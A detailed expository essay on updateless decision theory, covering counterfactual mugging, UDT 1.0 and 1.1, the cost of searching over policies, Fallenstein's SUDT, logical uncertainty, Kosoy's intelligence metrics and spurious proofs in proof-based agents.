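Quantum branches can't answer the question here, since Nesov set up the problem to exclude them. Dai looks to a larger collection, proposed by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which every mathematical structure exists as its own universe. Dai gives two main reasons for taking it seriously. One is that a complete collection can be simpler than any of its members. For example, a very short program can generate every computable universe, while singling out one of them may take a longer program. The other is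 that such a collection would explain why our universe seems fine-tuned for intelligent life.

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in algorithmic information theory, which measures simplicity by program length, disagreed. He called Dai's argument circular, since a universe made of all programs will naturally look simple to anyone who measures simplicity by programs. He also argued that a theory of everything that exists must specify where we are in it, which brings back the complexity it seemed to save. He expected agents that care about all universes to lose out to agents that care only about this one. Still, he put the chance of some hypothesis of this kind at about one third, and said the discussion had moved him a little towards Dai's view. Dai argued that such hypotheses will always keep enough weight to affect decisions.

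Suppose an agent gives the heads world a one-third chance of existing and would care about it as much as its own if it did. Paying then has an expected benefit of over $3,300, at a cost of $100. The argument therefore depends less on whether Tegmark is right than on whether the agent cares about the heads world.

An agent may reply that it cares only about the world it is in. Premise 2 then fails, however many other worlds exist. Dai lists this as an open problem for UDT. The theory's utility function assigns values to complete descriptions of worlds, so it can't represent a wish that things go well *here*, or *for me*. People seem to have such wishes, which philosophers call indexical values. Dai objects that they don't survive reflection. Someone who is about to be copied, for example, may want the two copies to share her money equally, but afterwards each copy may want more than half.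 This objection is a form of the dynamic-consistency argument, so anyone unmoved by that argument can ignore it.

If the weights represent how much an agent cares about each world, it is also hard to see how an agent could be mistaken about them. Two agents that weigh heads and tails differently would only have different tastes, and Dai asks where such preferences come from. Stastny accepts that a person might care about counterfactual worlds, but finds it harder to see why anyone should care about logically impossible ones.

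### What an agent would turn itself into

An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure might adopt UDT without accepting any of these arguments. An updateful agent evaluates actions by their expected utility, and rewriting itself is one such action. If it expects to meet Omega, turning itself into an agent that pays has higher expected utility than staying as it is. Supporters of UDT add that a theory is defective if following it leads agents to replace it, and that UDT does not have this defect.

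The last claim lacks a proof. A *tiling* theorem shows that an agent of some type would choose to be succeeded by agents of the same type. Demski's *Understanding Trust* treats tiling as a question of trust between an agent at one moment and an agent at another. Elsewhere, Demski wrote that he knew of no such theorem for UDT and that its stability was therefore only a conjecture. He also expected an agent with a broad enough prior to want to change.

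Demski questions whether UDT would preserve itself. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, gives a reason to doubt the earlier step, that an updateful agent would turn itself into an updateless one. In his example, Alice and Bob each build a successor, and the two successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send $10 to the other side. Alice follows EDT and can build either a successor that always defects, sending nothing, or one that follows updateless EDT, applying EDT with Alice's prior. She thinks there is an even chance that Bob will build an updateless successor, and that two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike. But she believes her own choice of design is no evidence about what Bob will build or what his successor will do. Nobody can observe or predict anyone else's choice.

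An updateless successor would cooperate. If it pays the $1, there is a 50% chance that Bob's successor is of the same type and also pays. If it keeps the $1, Bob's successor almost certainly sends nothing. Alice, however, thinks an updateless successor of Bob's will send the $10 whatever she builds, so she expects $5 from Bob's side regardless of her choice.

| | Alice's successor cooperates | Alice's successor defects |
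|---|---|---|
| Value to the updateless successor when it chooses an action | −$1 + $5 = $4 | about $0 |
| Value to Alice when she chooses a design | −$1 + $5 = $4 | $5 |

Alice therefore builds the defector. She has the same prior and utility function as an updateless successor, but their decisions are correlated with different things. The successor's action is evidence about what Bob's successor does, while Alice's choice of design isn't. Finnveden expects that, more generally, an EDT agent would want its successors to cooperate based on the agent's own correlations and ignore the successors' correlations. He also notes that if each side could see what the other had built, the updateless design would be much better.

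Finnveden thought the same argument would apply to a parent that was already updateless. Designing a successor is a different decision from the one the successor will make, and the parent's prior may connect the two decisions to different facts. If so, even an agent that followed updateless EDT would not always choose to keep following it.

Demski replied that tiling theorems always need assumptions, and that this case shows which one UDT requires: an agent's decision to make itself act in some way must have the same correlations as the later act. Yudkowsky had similarly said that the environment should respond only to the agent's policy, and never to the "rituals of cognition" that produce it. Finnveden agreed that the assumption would probably answer his example, but doubted that it usually holds. He compared a person who programs an AI to take some action with the superintelligence that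 decides, a thousand years later, whether to take it. The person's choice would correlate mainly with those of other people and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's mainly with those of other superintelligences. Demski thought that choosing a sensible successor where the assumption fails would still count in UDT's favour.

The self-modification argument shows that an agent that updates will often want to modify itself. But it shows that the agent would become updateless and stay that way only if we assume that a decision to change has the same correlations as the decisions that follow from it.

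### Why take an average at all?

All these arguments rank policies by their average utility under the prior. Nesov has since questioned whether an updateless agent has any reason to do this. Much of the support for expected utility comes from coherence arguments, which show that an agent's choices conflict with each other unless it acts as if it were maximising some average. An updateless agent makes only one choice, its policy, so there are no other choices for it to conflict with.

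An agent that follows UDT can satisfy the independence axiom in its preferences over whole policies, though some people argue that UDT violates the axiom and so conflicts with expected utility. Independence is one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of maximising expected utility. If an agent prefers A to B, independence requires it to prefer an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. The alleged violation is that an agent that pays Omega prefers keeping $100 to losing it, yet chooses a policy that loses it on tails. But the two policies also differ on heads, where the policy of paying yields $10,000 and the policy of refusing yields nothing. The outcome C is therefore not the same in both, so the axiom doesn't apply to this choice.

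Worlds ruled out by the evidence can still count, but Nesov asked whether they must. Critics usually argue that an agent that violates the expected utility axioms can be offered a series of trades, each attractive on its own, that together leave it poorer. But an agent that chooses a complete policy considers the whole series at once, so it can avoid a certain loss by rejecting any policy that does worse than another in every world. Many decision rules besides expected utility also reject such policies.

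Suppose an agent never updates, but ranks policies by their worst outcome instead of their average. This agent refuses to pay Omega, because paying could leave it $100 poorer and refusing loses nothing. If Alice followed the same rule in the card game with Bob, she would still hide her Low card, because hiding both cards never loses her more than 25 cents, while every other policy risks a dollar. So an agent can have a reason to hide the card without averaging over worlds, but paying Omega requires a rule that weighs a possible gain of $10,000 against a possible loss of $100.

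Someone with the attitude to risk described in the last section may plan to keep a guaranteed $1 million and turn down a gamble that might pay $5 million, but prefer the gamble if she first learns that the number drawn is not above 11. Decision theorists have used such reversals to defend independence, because an agent that obeys the axiom never has them. McClennen's resolute chooser also avoids them, by keeping to her plan, but she doesn't have to obey independence. McClennen concluded that the theory of rational choice is less deterministic than many people suppose. A defender of UDT who uses resoluteness to explain why an agent should keep to a policy therefore gives up one of the usual reasons for ranking policies by expected utility.

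## How does an updateless agent compute its choice?

An agent that ranks policies by their prior expected utility needs a way to find the best one. With two observations and two actions, it can compare all four policies in a table, but Dai wanted a procedure that an AI could in principle follow in any situation. The procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is now called UDT 1.0. In 2010 Dai found a simple problem that UDT 1.0 seemed unable to solve, and replaced it with UDT 1.1.

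### Worlds as programs

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can read its own source code, S. It receives an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensor data, and must return an output Y, its decision. It can't find Y by running S, because the question is what S should be.

To choose an output Y, the algorithm must compute what difference Y makes. Suppose a program P calls the agent's decision algorithm, S, as a subroutine with input X. If S returns Y instead of Z, P may run differently from that point on. Dai treats each possible world as a *world program*, which may call S in one place, in several or in none. The choice can also affect a program that never calls S, if that program contains another subroutine that always returns the same output as S, or always returns the first bit of that output.

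The agent doesn't know which program is its own world, so it works with a list, P1, P2, P3 and so on. A complete record of how one program runs is an *execution history*. A utility function U gives a number to each sequence E = (E1, E2, E3, …), which contains one history for each program. When S receives X, it goes through three steps:

1. For each possible output Y, it estimates how probable each sequence E would be if S returned Y on input X.
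2. It multiplies each of those probabilities by U(E) and adds up the results to get the expected utility of Y.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility, Y*.

Dai assigned the estimates in step 1 to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, a stand-in for a theory of logical uncertainty that did not yet exist.

The prior weights of the worlds are part of U, while the probabilities in step 1 concern only how the programs would run. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, U(E) is the sum of each history's utility multiplied by the prior weight of its program. The agent learns from the input X only which calls to S its choice controls.

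### Running the counterfactual mugging

Dai wrote the counterfactual mugging as a short Python program in which the agent starts with $100. With Dai's heads and tails swapped to match the usual convention, the program amounts to this:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails" and S("tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "heads" and predict(S, "tails") == "pay":
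        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

Here `S("tails")` is what the agent does when it hears that the coin landed tails, and `predict(S, "tails")` is Omega's forecast of that. Running the program with heads gives one world and running it with tails gives the other, each with a weight of one half. The agent has heard "tails", so that is its input. If Omega predicts perfectly:

- returning "pay" leaves $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, which is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050
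- returning "refuse" leaves $100 on both, which is worth $100

The agent pays, because the forecast in the heads world depends on S.

If Omega is fallible, the agent has to examine the prediction function and estimate how strongly the forecast depends on the agent's output. Paying costs 0.5 × $100 = $50 in prior expectation. If returning "pay" makes Omega one percentage point more likely to forecast payment, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000, which is also $50. So the agent should pay if its output raises that probability by more than one percentage point, as it would with an Omega that is right 51 per cent of the time.

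### Two choices that have to match

UDT 1.0 evaluates outputs only for the input it has received. It estimates what it would do on other inputs, just as it estimates facts about the rest of the world. This causes problems when the best output for one input depends on the output for another.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, shows it to the agent and offers it either $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates the agent to find out what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Taking $20 either way is plainly the best plan. But an agent running UDT 1.0 that sees heads doesn't know what it would do on tails. Say that it gives a probability of q to picking $10 there, and thinks that its present choice makes no difference to q. Then:

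- picking $10 is worth 10q
- picking $20 is worth 20(1 − q)

The agent picks $10 if q is greater than 2/3. If it makes the same estimate after seeing tails, it picks $10 then too. It ends up with $10 when it could have had $20, and it correctly expected to pick $10 on the other side of the coin. An agent that updated on the coin would make the same comparison and mistake, so not updating doesn't help here.

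An agent that was sure its two choices would match would compare $10 with $20 and pick $20. Dai's original counterexample can't be solved that way. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and has each pick option A or option B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 if they pick different options, and nothing if they pick the same one. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will make the same choice, both options look worth $0. If it assumes that copy 2 will make the opposite choice, both look worth $10, so it needs a way to break the tie, such as taking A because it comes first in the alphabet. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so neither gets anything.

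### Choosing a whole policy at once

An agent running UDT 1.1 begins by setting its input aside. It scores every policy f that it could follow, and finds

f* = argmax_f Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

where argmax_f picks out the policy that makes the sum largest, and M(f, E) is the estimated probability that the world programs would run as in E if the agent followed f. Only then does it use the input X, to look up and return f*(X). A comment under Dai's 2009 post had already suggested something similar. It imagined that the agent's creator had enough time to write a giant table with the best output for every possible input, and had the agent return whatever the table listed for X.

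*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short 2011 note by McAllister, defines UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 exactly. UDT 1.0 uses the estimate M(X, Y, E), the probability of E if the agent returns Y on input X. The main change in UDT 1.1 is to replace this with M(f, E), the probability of E if the agent chooses its outputs using f, a function from inputs to outputs. McAllister adds that M doesn't need the full source code of the world programs, as long as it can supply the probabilities. An agent that remembers the best function, f*, never has to calculate another expected utility, since it can look up every later decision.

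There are four policies for the coin and the two sums of money. Picking $20 on both sides is worth $20, picking $10 on both sides is worth $10, and the two policies that pick different sums on the two sides are worth nothing, so the agent picks $20. In the copying game, two policies tie for best. One assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2, and the other does the reverse. Because the copies run the same code, they both choose the same one of these policies, which gives them different options.

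Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies can't do worse than conditioning, because an agent that chooses policies can always pick the one a conditioning agent would follow. By the same argument, UDT 1.1 can't do worse than UDT 1.0, because the policies it compares include whatever pattern of choices UDT 1.0 would produce.

The repair works only for agents with the same code and the same preferences. If Omega labelled the copies with a spade and a club instead of numbers, two agents with different code might list the symbols in different orders and break the tie differently. Agents with different preferences are a harder problem, and Dai suspected that reasoning about how their choices correlate would not always lead them to a good and fair outcome.

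### Would a better estimate make the repair unnecessary?

One reply to Dai is that UDT 1.0's only flaw is the quality of its estimates. Suppose that in the copying game, copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will pick B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will pick A. Copy 1 then picks A, copy 2 picks B, and both get paid.

A critic called this cheating, because anyone free to choose M can make the agent do anything, including the worst thing available. The defender answered with three conditions on M that don't refer to the right answer. First, M must assign certainty to a single result for each output. Second, its forecast for the output the agent chooses must come true. Third, its forecast for an output the agent rejects must match what would have happened if someone had changed only that output and left the other copy alone. In the copying game, every M that meets these conditions leads the copies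 to pick different options. The critic was still unconvinced, because two such estimates exist, each the mirror image of the other, and the problem gives the agent no basis for believing either one with certainty.

The coin case is a bigger problem for this reply. If the agent is certain, whichever side it sees, that it would pick $10 on the other, it picks $10, as forecast. Switching to $20 on one side alone would indeed have got it nothing. All three conditions hold, yet the agent gets only half the money it could have. An accurate estimate isn't enough, because accurately predicting a bad choice can lead the agent to make it. Without the repair, M would have to predict the better pattern *because* it is better, which requires comparing whole patterns, as UDT 1.1 does.

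### The cost of comparing every policy

With k possible actions and n possible observations, there are k^n policies. UDT 1.0 needs to score only the k outputs available for the input it has received.

The number n can be enormous, because Dai's input X includes everything the agent remembers. Suppose the agent acts T times, choosing between two actions each time, and receives a yes-or-no signal between actions. There are then 2^T − 1 histories after which it might have to act. Acting five times gives 31 histories and about two billion policies, and acting ten times gives 1,023 histories and about 10^308 policies.

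No shortcut works for every problem. For any policy, one can describe a world that rewards the agent for following that policy exactly and punishes any deviation. An agent that has to be ready for every such world can't safely leave any policy out of its search.

The copying game is equivalent to a game with one forgetful player, who makes copy 1's choice, forgets it, and then makes copy 2's choice. The best strategy for this player, judged from the start of the game, is the policy that UDT 1.1 looks for. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that finding the best strategy in games with forgetting is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all such games would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The problem remains NP-hard even if the player never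 has more than two actions, never faces the same decision twice in one play, and finishes every play within four moves. If the player remembers everything, a computer can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game.

Tewolde and colleagues therefore also study a weaker goal, an *equilibrium*, in which the player can't gain by changing only what it does at one kind of decision point. The best strategy is always an equilibrium, but so are some worse strategies, such as picking $10 on both sides of the coin.

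### When it is safe to choose one action at a time

An agent can avoid the search if each choice makes its own separate contribution to the total. In symbols, the prior expected utility of a policy f must have the form

EU(f) = c + Σ_x g_x(f(x))

where c is a constant and g_x(f(x)) is the amount that the action for input x adds, whatever the agent does on other inputs. The best policy is then the one that contains the best action for each input. UDT 1.0 finds each of those actions even if it is quite wrong about its other choices, and filling in the whole policy takes k × n scores instead of k^n.

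This condition is looser than locality, because an action's contribution can include its effects in worlds where the agent never sees x. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where Omega charges on both sides of the coin, paying on heads costs 0.5 × $100 = $50 in expectation and earns 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 from the tails world, so it adds $4,950 whether or not the agent would pay on tails. The same holds for paying on tails, so UDT 1.0 pays on both sides without comparing policies, even though locality fails completely.

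In the coin case, if the agent takes $20 with probability a on heads and b on tails, its expected winnings are 20ab + 10(1 − a)(1 − b). Because a and b are multiplied together, the value of each choice depends on the other.

In *UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts on adapting UDT to agents with limited computing power, Diffractor (2024) looks for cases where something close to UDT 1.0 is good enough. The sequence starts with problems in which the probability of each next observation is a sum of separate contributions from the agent's choices. Describing such a problem takes far fewer numbers than describing one in which each probability can depend on the whole policy in any way.

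Even then, utility may not split up so neatly. In one example from the sequence, an agent can take a safe 0.5 units of utility or fight a monster for 1 unit, but it gets nothing if the monster is ready for it. The monster is ready with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent chooses to fight. The agent's expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p)

The prior expected value is 0.5 if the agent never fights and 0 if it always does. It is highest, at 0.5625, when the agent fights one time in four.

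For problems like this, the sequence suggests improving the policy in small steps. The agent estimates what it currently tends to do, works out which action it would be better to take slightly more often, and takes that action. It fights if it thinks it fights less than a quarter of the time, and plays safe if it thinks it fights more often than that. As long as its estimates keep up with its behaviour, it should end up fighting about a quarter of the time.

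In the coin case, though, this method fails in the same place as UDT 1.0. An agent that expects to pick $10 on the other side with a probability above 2/3 finds it better to pick $10 more often, so the probability stays above 2/3. In general, small steps can lead to a policy that no small change can improve, even though a very different policy would be better. Diffractor accepts this risk because small steps have tended to work well in other problems with very many choices to adjust, but the sequence doesn't prove that they will work here. Diffractor planned ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but the index lists only five.

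### A version with nothing left to estimate

Fallenstein, in *SUDT* (2014), took the opposite approach and simplified the problem until the whole theory fitted into a few definitions. SUDT stands for Simple Updateless Decision Theory. A decision problem in SUDT consists of:

- a finite set of possible worlds, with a prior probability P(w) for each world w
- a finite set of situations in which the agent may have to choose, and the actions available in each
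- a set of outcomes, with a utility u for each
- a function o(w, π) that gives the outcome of following policy π in world w

The agent should follow the policy with the highest prior expected utility, now written as

Σ_w P(w) u(o(w, π))

This formulation does not use Dai's M, because whoever sets up the problem supplies the function o, which specifies what would happen under every policy, including what any predictor would predict.

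Fallenstein's first example is a harsher counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It lands heads, and Omega asks the agent to say H or T. If the agent says H, Omega will create an AI that is friendly to humanity, and if it says T, Omega will destroy the world. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have predicted the agent's answer, then destroyed the world if the prediction was H and created the friendly AI if it was T. If the good outcome has a utility of 1 and the bad one 0, the expected utility before the toss is 1/1000 for saying H and 999/1000 for saying T. SUDT recommends saying T, even though the agent knows that the coin landed heads and that saying T will end the world.

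In the second example, a million people all want the same outcome. Omega puts them in separate rooms and tosses the same coin. On heads, it asks everyone to say H or T, and the outcome is good only if they all say H. On tails, it asks one person chosen at random, and the outcome is good only if that person says T. If everyone's policy is to say H, the chance of a good outcome is 0.001. If m people would say T, with m at least 1, the chance is 0.999 × m/1,000,000. The chance is highest, at 0.999, when everyone would say T.

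A person who updates on being asked will put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads, since on tails Omega would probably have asked somebody else. If everyone reasons this way and says H, they almost certainly lose. Using the prior isn't enough if they choose one action at a time. Someone who is sure that the other 999,999 would say H will also say H, because that gives a 0.001 chance of success, while saying T gives about 0.000001. To reach a 0.999 chance of success, they have to evaluate the policy for everyone at once. Fallenstein notes that when several policies are equally good, people who can't talk to each other may still not know which one to follow.

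These definitions don't record which situations arise in which worlds. Fallenstein points out that this makes it hard to see from the formula why anyone would disagree with the answer. A commenter expressed the disagreement in the utility function by making the agent care only about the world it is in. In the mugging with the biased coin, the tails world then adds the same amount to both policies' expected utility, so SUDT recommends saying H, as updating does.

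Fallenstein agreed that the two are equivalent in that problem, and replied that a decision theory isn't meant to specify what agents should value. But the two differ when the agent's choice determines whether it will exist. Its decision then depends on how much utility it assigns to outcomes in which it doesn't exist, and ordinary updating has no corresponding number.

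## How can uncertainty about logic do the work of updating?

Fallenstein's SUDT assumes that the outcome of every policy in every world is given. An agent running Dai's procedure has to estimate these outcomes itself, and its estimates serve the purpose that conditioning serves for an ordinary Bayesian. The weights of the world programs never change. When the agent receives an input X, it still has to answer the logical question of how the world programs run if its algorithm S returns Y on X.

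### Four programs and a thermometer

Let w_i be the fixed weight of world program P_i, and let u_i be the utility of the way that program runs. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, returning Y on input X has the value

V(Y) = Σ_i w_i E[u_i | S(X) = Y]

The programs are fully specified, so the expectation E covers only the agent's uncertainty about how they run. If a program does not depend on what S returns on X, E[u_i | S(X) = Y] is the same for every Y. Such programs add a constant to V, so only the others affect the choice.

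Suppose S controls the heating in a greenhouse. It receives a thermometer reading, "cold" or "mild", and returns "heat" or "wait". The crop is worth 100, heating costs 30, and a frost kills the crop if the heating is off. S has just received "cold", and it is sure it would return "wait" on "mild".

| World program | Weight | Reading | Utility if S heats on "cold" | Utility if S waits on "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
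| P1: frost | 0.2 | cold | 70 | 0 |
| P2: no frost | 0.2 | cold | 70 | 100 |
| P3: no frost | 0.5 | mild | 100 | 100 |
| P4: frost | 0.1 | mild | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 78 | 70 |

P3 and P4 contribute 50 to each total. Without them, heating scores 28 and waiting scores 20. An agent that updated on the reading would delete the same two rows and raise the weights of P1 and P2 to one half each, which gives 70 for heating and 50 for waiting. The updateless agent's 28 and 20 are these scores multiplied by 0.4, the total weight of P1 and P2, so both agents heat.

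In a variant with a predictor, the thermometer in P3 still reads "mild", but the electricity supplier's engineers study the source code of S and work out what it returns on "cold". If it returns "heat", the supplier charges 30 for keeping power in reserve. If the engineers never make a mistake, P3 is worth only 70 when S heats on "cold", and the totals become 63 for heating and 70 for waiting. The updateless agent therefore waits. The updateful agent has deleted P3, so it still compares 70 with 50 and turns on the heating.

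If the engineers sometimes misread the code, the agent has to judge how closely their answer follows its own output, as it does with a fallible Omega. If returning "heat" raises the probability of the charge by d, the agent should wait when 0.5 × 30 × d is more than 8, that is, when d is above about 0.53. P3 fixes both the code of S and the engineers' method, so the agent's uncertainty about d is about what follows from them and does not involve the weights.

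In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2010), confirmed to a reader that this restriction to the programs that call S on X replaces Bayesian updating. Another reader objected that in the counterfactual mugging, the agent never hears "tails" if the coin lands heads, yet what it would choose on hearing "tails" still matters in that case. The reply was that Omega's model of the agent hearing "tails" counts as an instance of the agent with that input, even if the model only matches the agent's behaviour and the input is false in that world. By the same standard, the engineers' calculation in P3 is an instance of S receiving "cold".

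A sceptic in that discussion complained that a blackjack player has no reason to think about the cards she drew in other universes. Slepnev agreed that the terms for those universes are constant and that she can consider only her own hand. The sceptic replied that she first has to check that they are constant, which takes effort. The objection is fair, because conditioning skips this check. Slepnev's defence was that UDT defines the quantity an agent should maximise, and a definition need not be a practical way to calculate, just as mathematicians define real numbers as infinite expansions that nobody can write out in full.

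### What an observation tells the agent

If the reading doesn't change any weights, what does the agent learn from it? Nesov answered in the same discussion that an observation changes the decision problem, by replacing the agent with one that can affect different places, and should not count as new knowledge.

Nesov made the point more precise in a comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a post about bets on mathematical facts. Given a collection of possible worlds, an agent may be unsure about:

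- its *location* in the collection, meaning which of the worlds contain the observation it is making (Nesov calls this indexical uncertainty)
- the *state* of the worlds, meaning what the collection as a whole is like
- *logic*, meaning abstract facts such as the result of a long calculation

When an agent looks into a box, it normally learns about its location among possible worlds, since the box is empty in some and full in others. Reading a calculator instead tells it something about the whole collection of worlds and nothing about its location among them, because every working calculator in every world gives the same answer to the same sum. Nesov therefore regarded uncertainty about logic as closer to uncertainty about state than to uncertainty about location. The boundary is not sharp, though, because the agent's collection of worlds and its prior determine which observations are like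 boxes and which are like calculators.

Nesov remarked that UDT's "secret weapon" is that it reduces all observations to questions of location. It ignores whatever they might reveal about abstract facts and relies on the agent's own reasoning for those. In the greenhouse, the state of each world follows from the code of its program, so S can work it out without a thermometer. This assumes, as Nesov thought UDT typically does, that the agent has more computing power than it needs. A weaker agent could learn some mathematics from a calculator, but it would lose that information if it treated the display as evidence only about its location.

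Even the word "location" can misleadingly suggest that an algorithm is in only one world. When asked whether the weights were just probabilities under another name, Slepnev wondered what they could be probabilities of. A sorting algorithm that receives the list 1, 3, 2 is running in every world where something calls it with that list, and from the algorithm's point of view there is no fact about which one it is in. On this view, when S receives "cold" it is in both P1 and P2 and chooses for both, rather than having a 50 per cent chance of being in P1.

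### A measure of intelligence that never updates

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of agents, worked out this division between fixed weights and logical expectations in unusual detail while trying to define intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed scoring an agent by its average success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Their average uses the *Solomonoff measure*, which gives a program L bits long a weight of 2^−L and gives each possible history of the universe the combined weight of the programs that generate it. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding one.

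Each extra bit of code halves a program's weight, even when no observation could distinguish it from a shorter program. Slepnev gives the example of a button that hurts a person in a sealed box if the same physical laws apply to her as to everyone else, but not if the laws contain a special exception that saves her. Nobody outside the box would ever see a difference. The exception takes extra code, so an updateless agent with Solomonoff weights cares more about the universes in which the button hurts her, and doesn't press it.

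Legg and Hutter's agent stands outside its environment and only exchanges actions and observations with it, so nothing in the environment can break the agent or alter its program. Kosoy wanted to score agents that are part of the physical universe. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* introduced the idea of measuring a program's intelligence by how good a decision it would be to load that program into a given machine.

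The score then depends on how one evaluates decisions. An evidential version gives extra weight to universes in which somebody is likely to load that program, whether or not the program makes those universes better. A causal version scores the program as if a miracle had put it into the machine, regardless of what came before. It favours programs that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even when a predictor has foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Kosoy tried to avoid both faults by using UDT.

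The version in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014) still updated a little. It gave less weight to universes that soon broke the rules of an assumed model of the machine. An agent that then discovered even a small violation early in the universe's history would have lost its grounds for trusting its own mind. This version also handled counterfactual mugging badly if the agent did not exist in the other world. Two weeks later Kosoy replaced it with

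I_U(q) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L[ U(Y(D)) | Q(X(T)) = q ] ] | N ]

The score I_U(q) is the intelligence of program q for an agent with utility function U. The other terms are:

- **D and Y(D).** D is a random program for the physical universe, and Y(D) is the history it generates. D comes from the raw Solomonoff measure, without conditioning on anything, even the agent's existence.
- **U(Y(D)).** This is the utility of that history, a number from 0 to 1.
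- **N and X.** N describes the machine that will run the agent, and X is an idealised universe where the machine always works as N specifies.
- **T and X(T).** T is a random program that generates such an idealised universe. It comes from the Solomonoff measure restricted to programs compatible with N.
- **Q(X(T)) = q.** Q reads the code loaded into the machine, so this is the supposition that the code in X(T) is q.
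- **E_L.** This is an expectation by logical probability, which takes D and T as given and asks what utility follows if the supposition holds.

T and D are separate random draws, and nothing in X can physically affect Y, so the choice of q affects the score only through logic. T roughly models how the agent gets its code, whether from an engineer or from evolution. If Y(D) contains a similar process, then supposing that the process in X(T) produces q has implications for what the process in Y(D) produces.

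In the counterfactual mugging, D might be a program in which the coin lands heads or one in which it lands tails. If the agent's code is a program that pays, then the agent hands over $100 in the tails history and Omega predicts payment in the heads history. Both histories keep their original weights, so if those weights are equal and utility rises in proportion to money, the program that pays scores higher.

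Kosoy defines E_L one binary digit at a time, using randomly generated strings of bits that are read as proofs. The probability that the k-th digit of the utility is 1 is the chance that such a string proves "if Q(X(T)) = q, then the k-th digit is 1", given that it proves either this or the matching statement with 0. A short string is more likely to come up than a long one, so short proofs count for more. Multiplying each digit's probability by 2^−k and adding the results gives the expected utility.

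The fixed weights depend on program length, which varies with the programming language, and Slepnev took this as proof that the Solomonoff measure can't settle which prior to use. The measure is also uncomputable. One commenter pointed out that people give heads and tails equal weight in the mugging only because they know of no reason why either should have shorter programs. They are using their uncertainty about the Solomonoff weights in place of the weights themselves. An agent can therefore be unsure what the measure is even though it never changes.

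The supposition inside E_L creates another difficulty. For most choices of T, the code in X(T) is not q, so the supposition is false, and in ordinary logic a false supposition implies anything. If the axioms can prove it false, there is a proof that the digit is 1 and another that it is 0, and the score depends on which kind of proof is shorter.

### Valid proofs, bad choices

Dai had left all such matters to the mathematical intuition subroutine, and even averaging utilities by logical probability was a temporary assumption in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. One way to fill the gap is to use proofs instead of probabilities. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes such a model, which Slepnev invented. The agent, A, has the complete code of its universe and of itself. For each action, it searches for a proof that "if A takes this action, the utility is u" for some number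 u. It then takes the action with the highest u. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

Suppose that the universe pays 5 for one action, "five", and 10 for the other, "ten". The agent can read this off the code, so short proofs of both payoffs exist. But suppose also that A accepts the first proof it finds for each action, and knows its own search order well enough to establish that any proof of "if A takes ten, the utility is 0" would turn up before any other proof about ten. Then the following argument is valid:

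1. Suppose that the axioms prove that A takes five.
2. They then also prove that A does not take ten.
3. Since a false supposition implies anything, they prove "if A takes ten, the utility is 0".
4. A finds that proof first, so it records 0 for ten.
5. A records 5 for five. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes five.

The argument shows that if the axioms prove that A takes five, then A takes five. The axioms are strong enough to prove this if-then statement themselves. By Löb's theorem, whenever they prove "if P is provable, then P", they also prove P. So they prove that A takes five. Assuming they prove only truths, A does take five and gets half of what it could have had.

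Every statement that A relied on is true. "If A takes ten, the utility is 0" is true because A never takes ten, just as "if Paris is in Spain, the moon is made of cheese" is true in formal logic. Logicians on LessWrong call such a statement a *spurious counterfactual* because it doesn't show what would have happened if A had taken ten.

A searcher could find a proof like this by accident. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* first describes a malicious searcher, which gives the agent a valid but spurious proof that the worse action is best. It then describes a universe that carries out a long calculation before paying 10 for the better action. The genuine proof has to follow that calculation, so it becomes longer, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stays about the same length. To save time, a module might first check the actions likely to have shorter proofs. This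 seems harmless, but it could lead the module to find the spurious proof first. A mathematical intuition module therefore has to do more than return only valid arguments.

Nesov proposed a patch known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before its normal search, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. Taking the action would make the proved statement false, so if the axioms prove only truths, no such proof can exist, and step 3 lacks the proof it needs.

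Benson-Tilsen found that agents which know their own search order need a remedy of this kind. To be sure of finding the best action whatever the payoffs are, such an agent must begin its search for every action by looking for a proof that the action leads to the highest possible utility. If the axioms ruled out some action, that search would produce a spurious proof in the action's favour, and the agent would take an action that the axioms had ruled out. But the remedy works by keeping the agent ignorant about itself, and it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the remedy.

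Even an agent that can't rule out an action may prove the wrong consequence of taking it. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 yields a utility of 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 yields 5. Mathematicians are confident of Peano arithmetic's consistency, so action 1 would intuitively yield 10. The agent takes action 1 only if the axioms prove that "if I take action 1, the utility is 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

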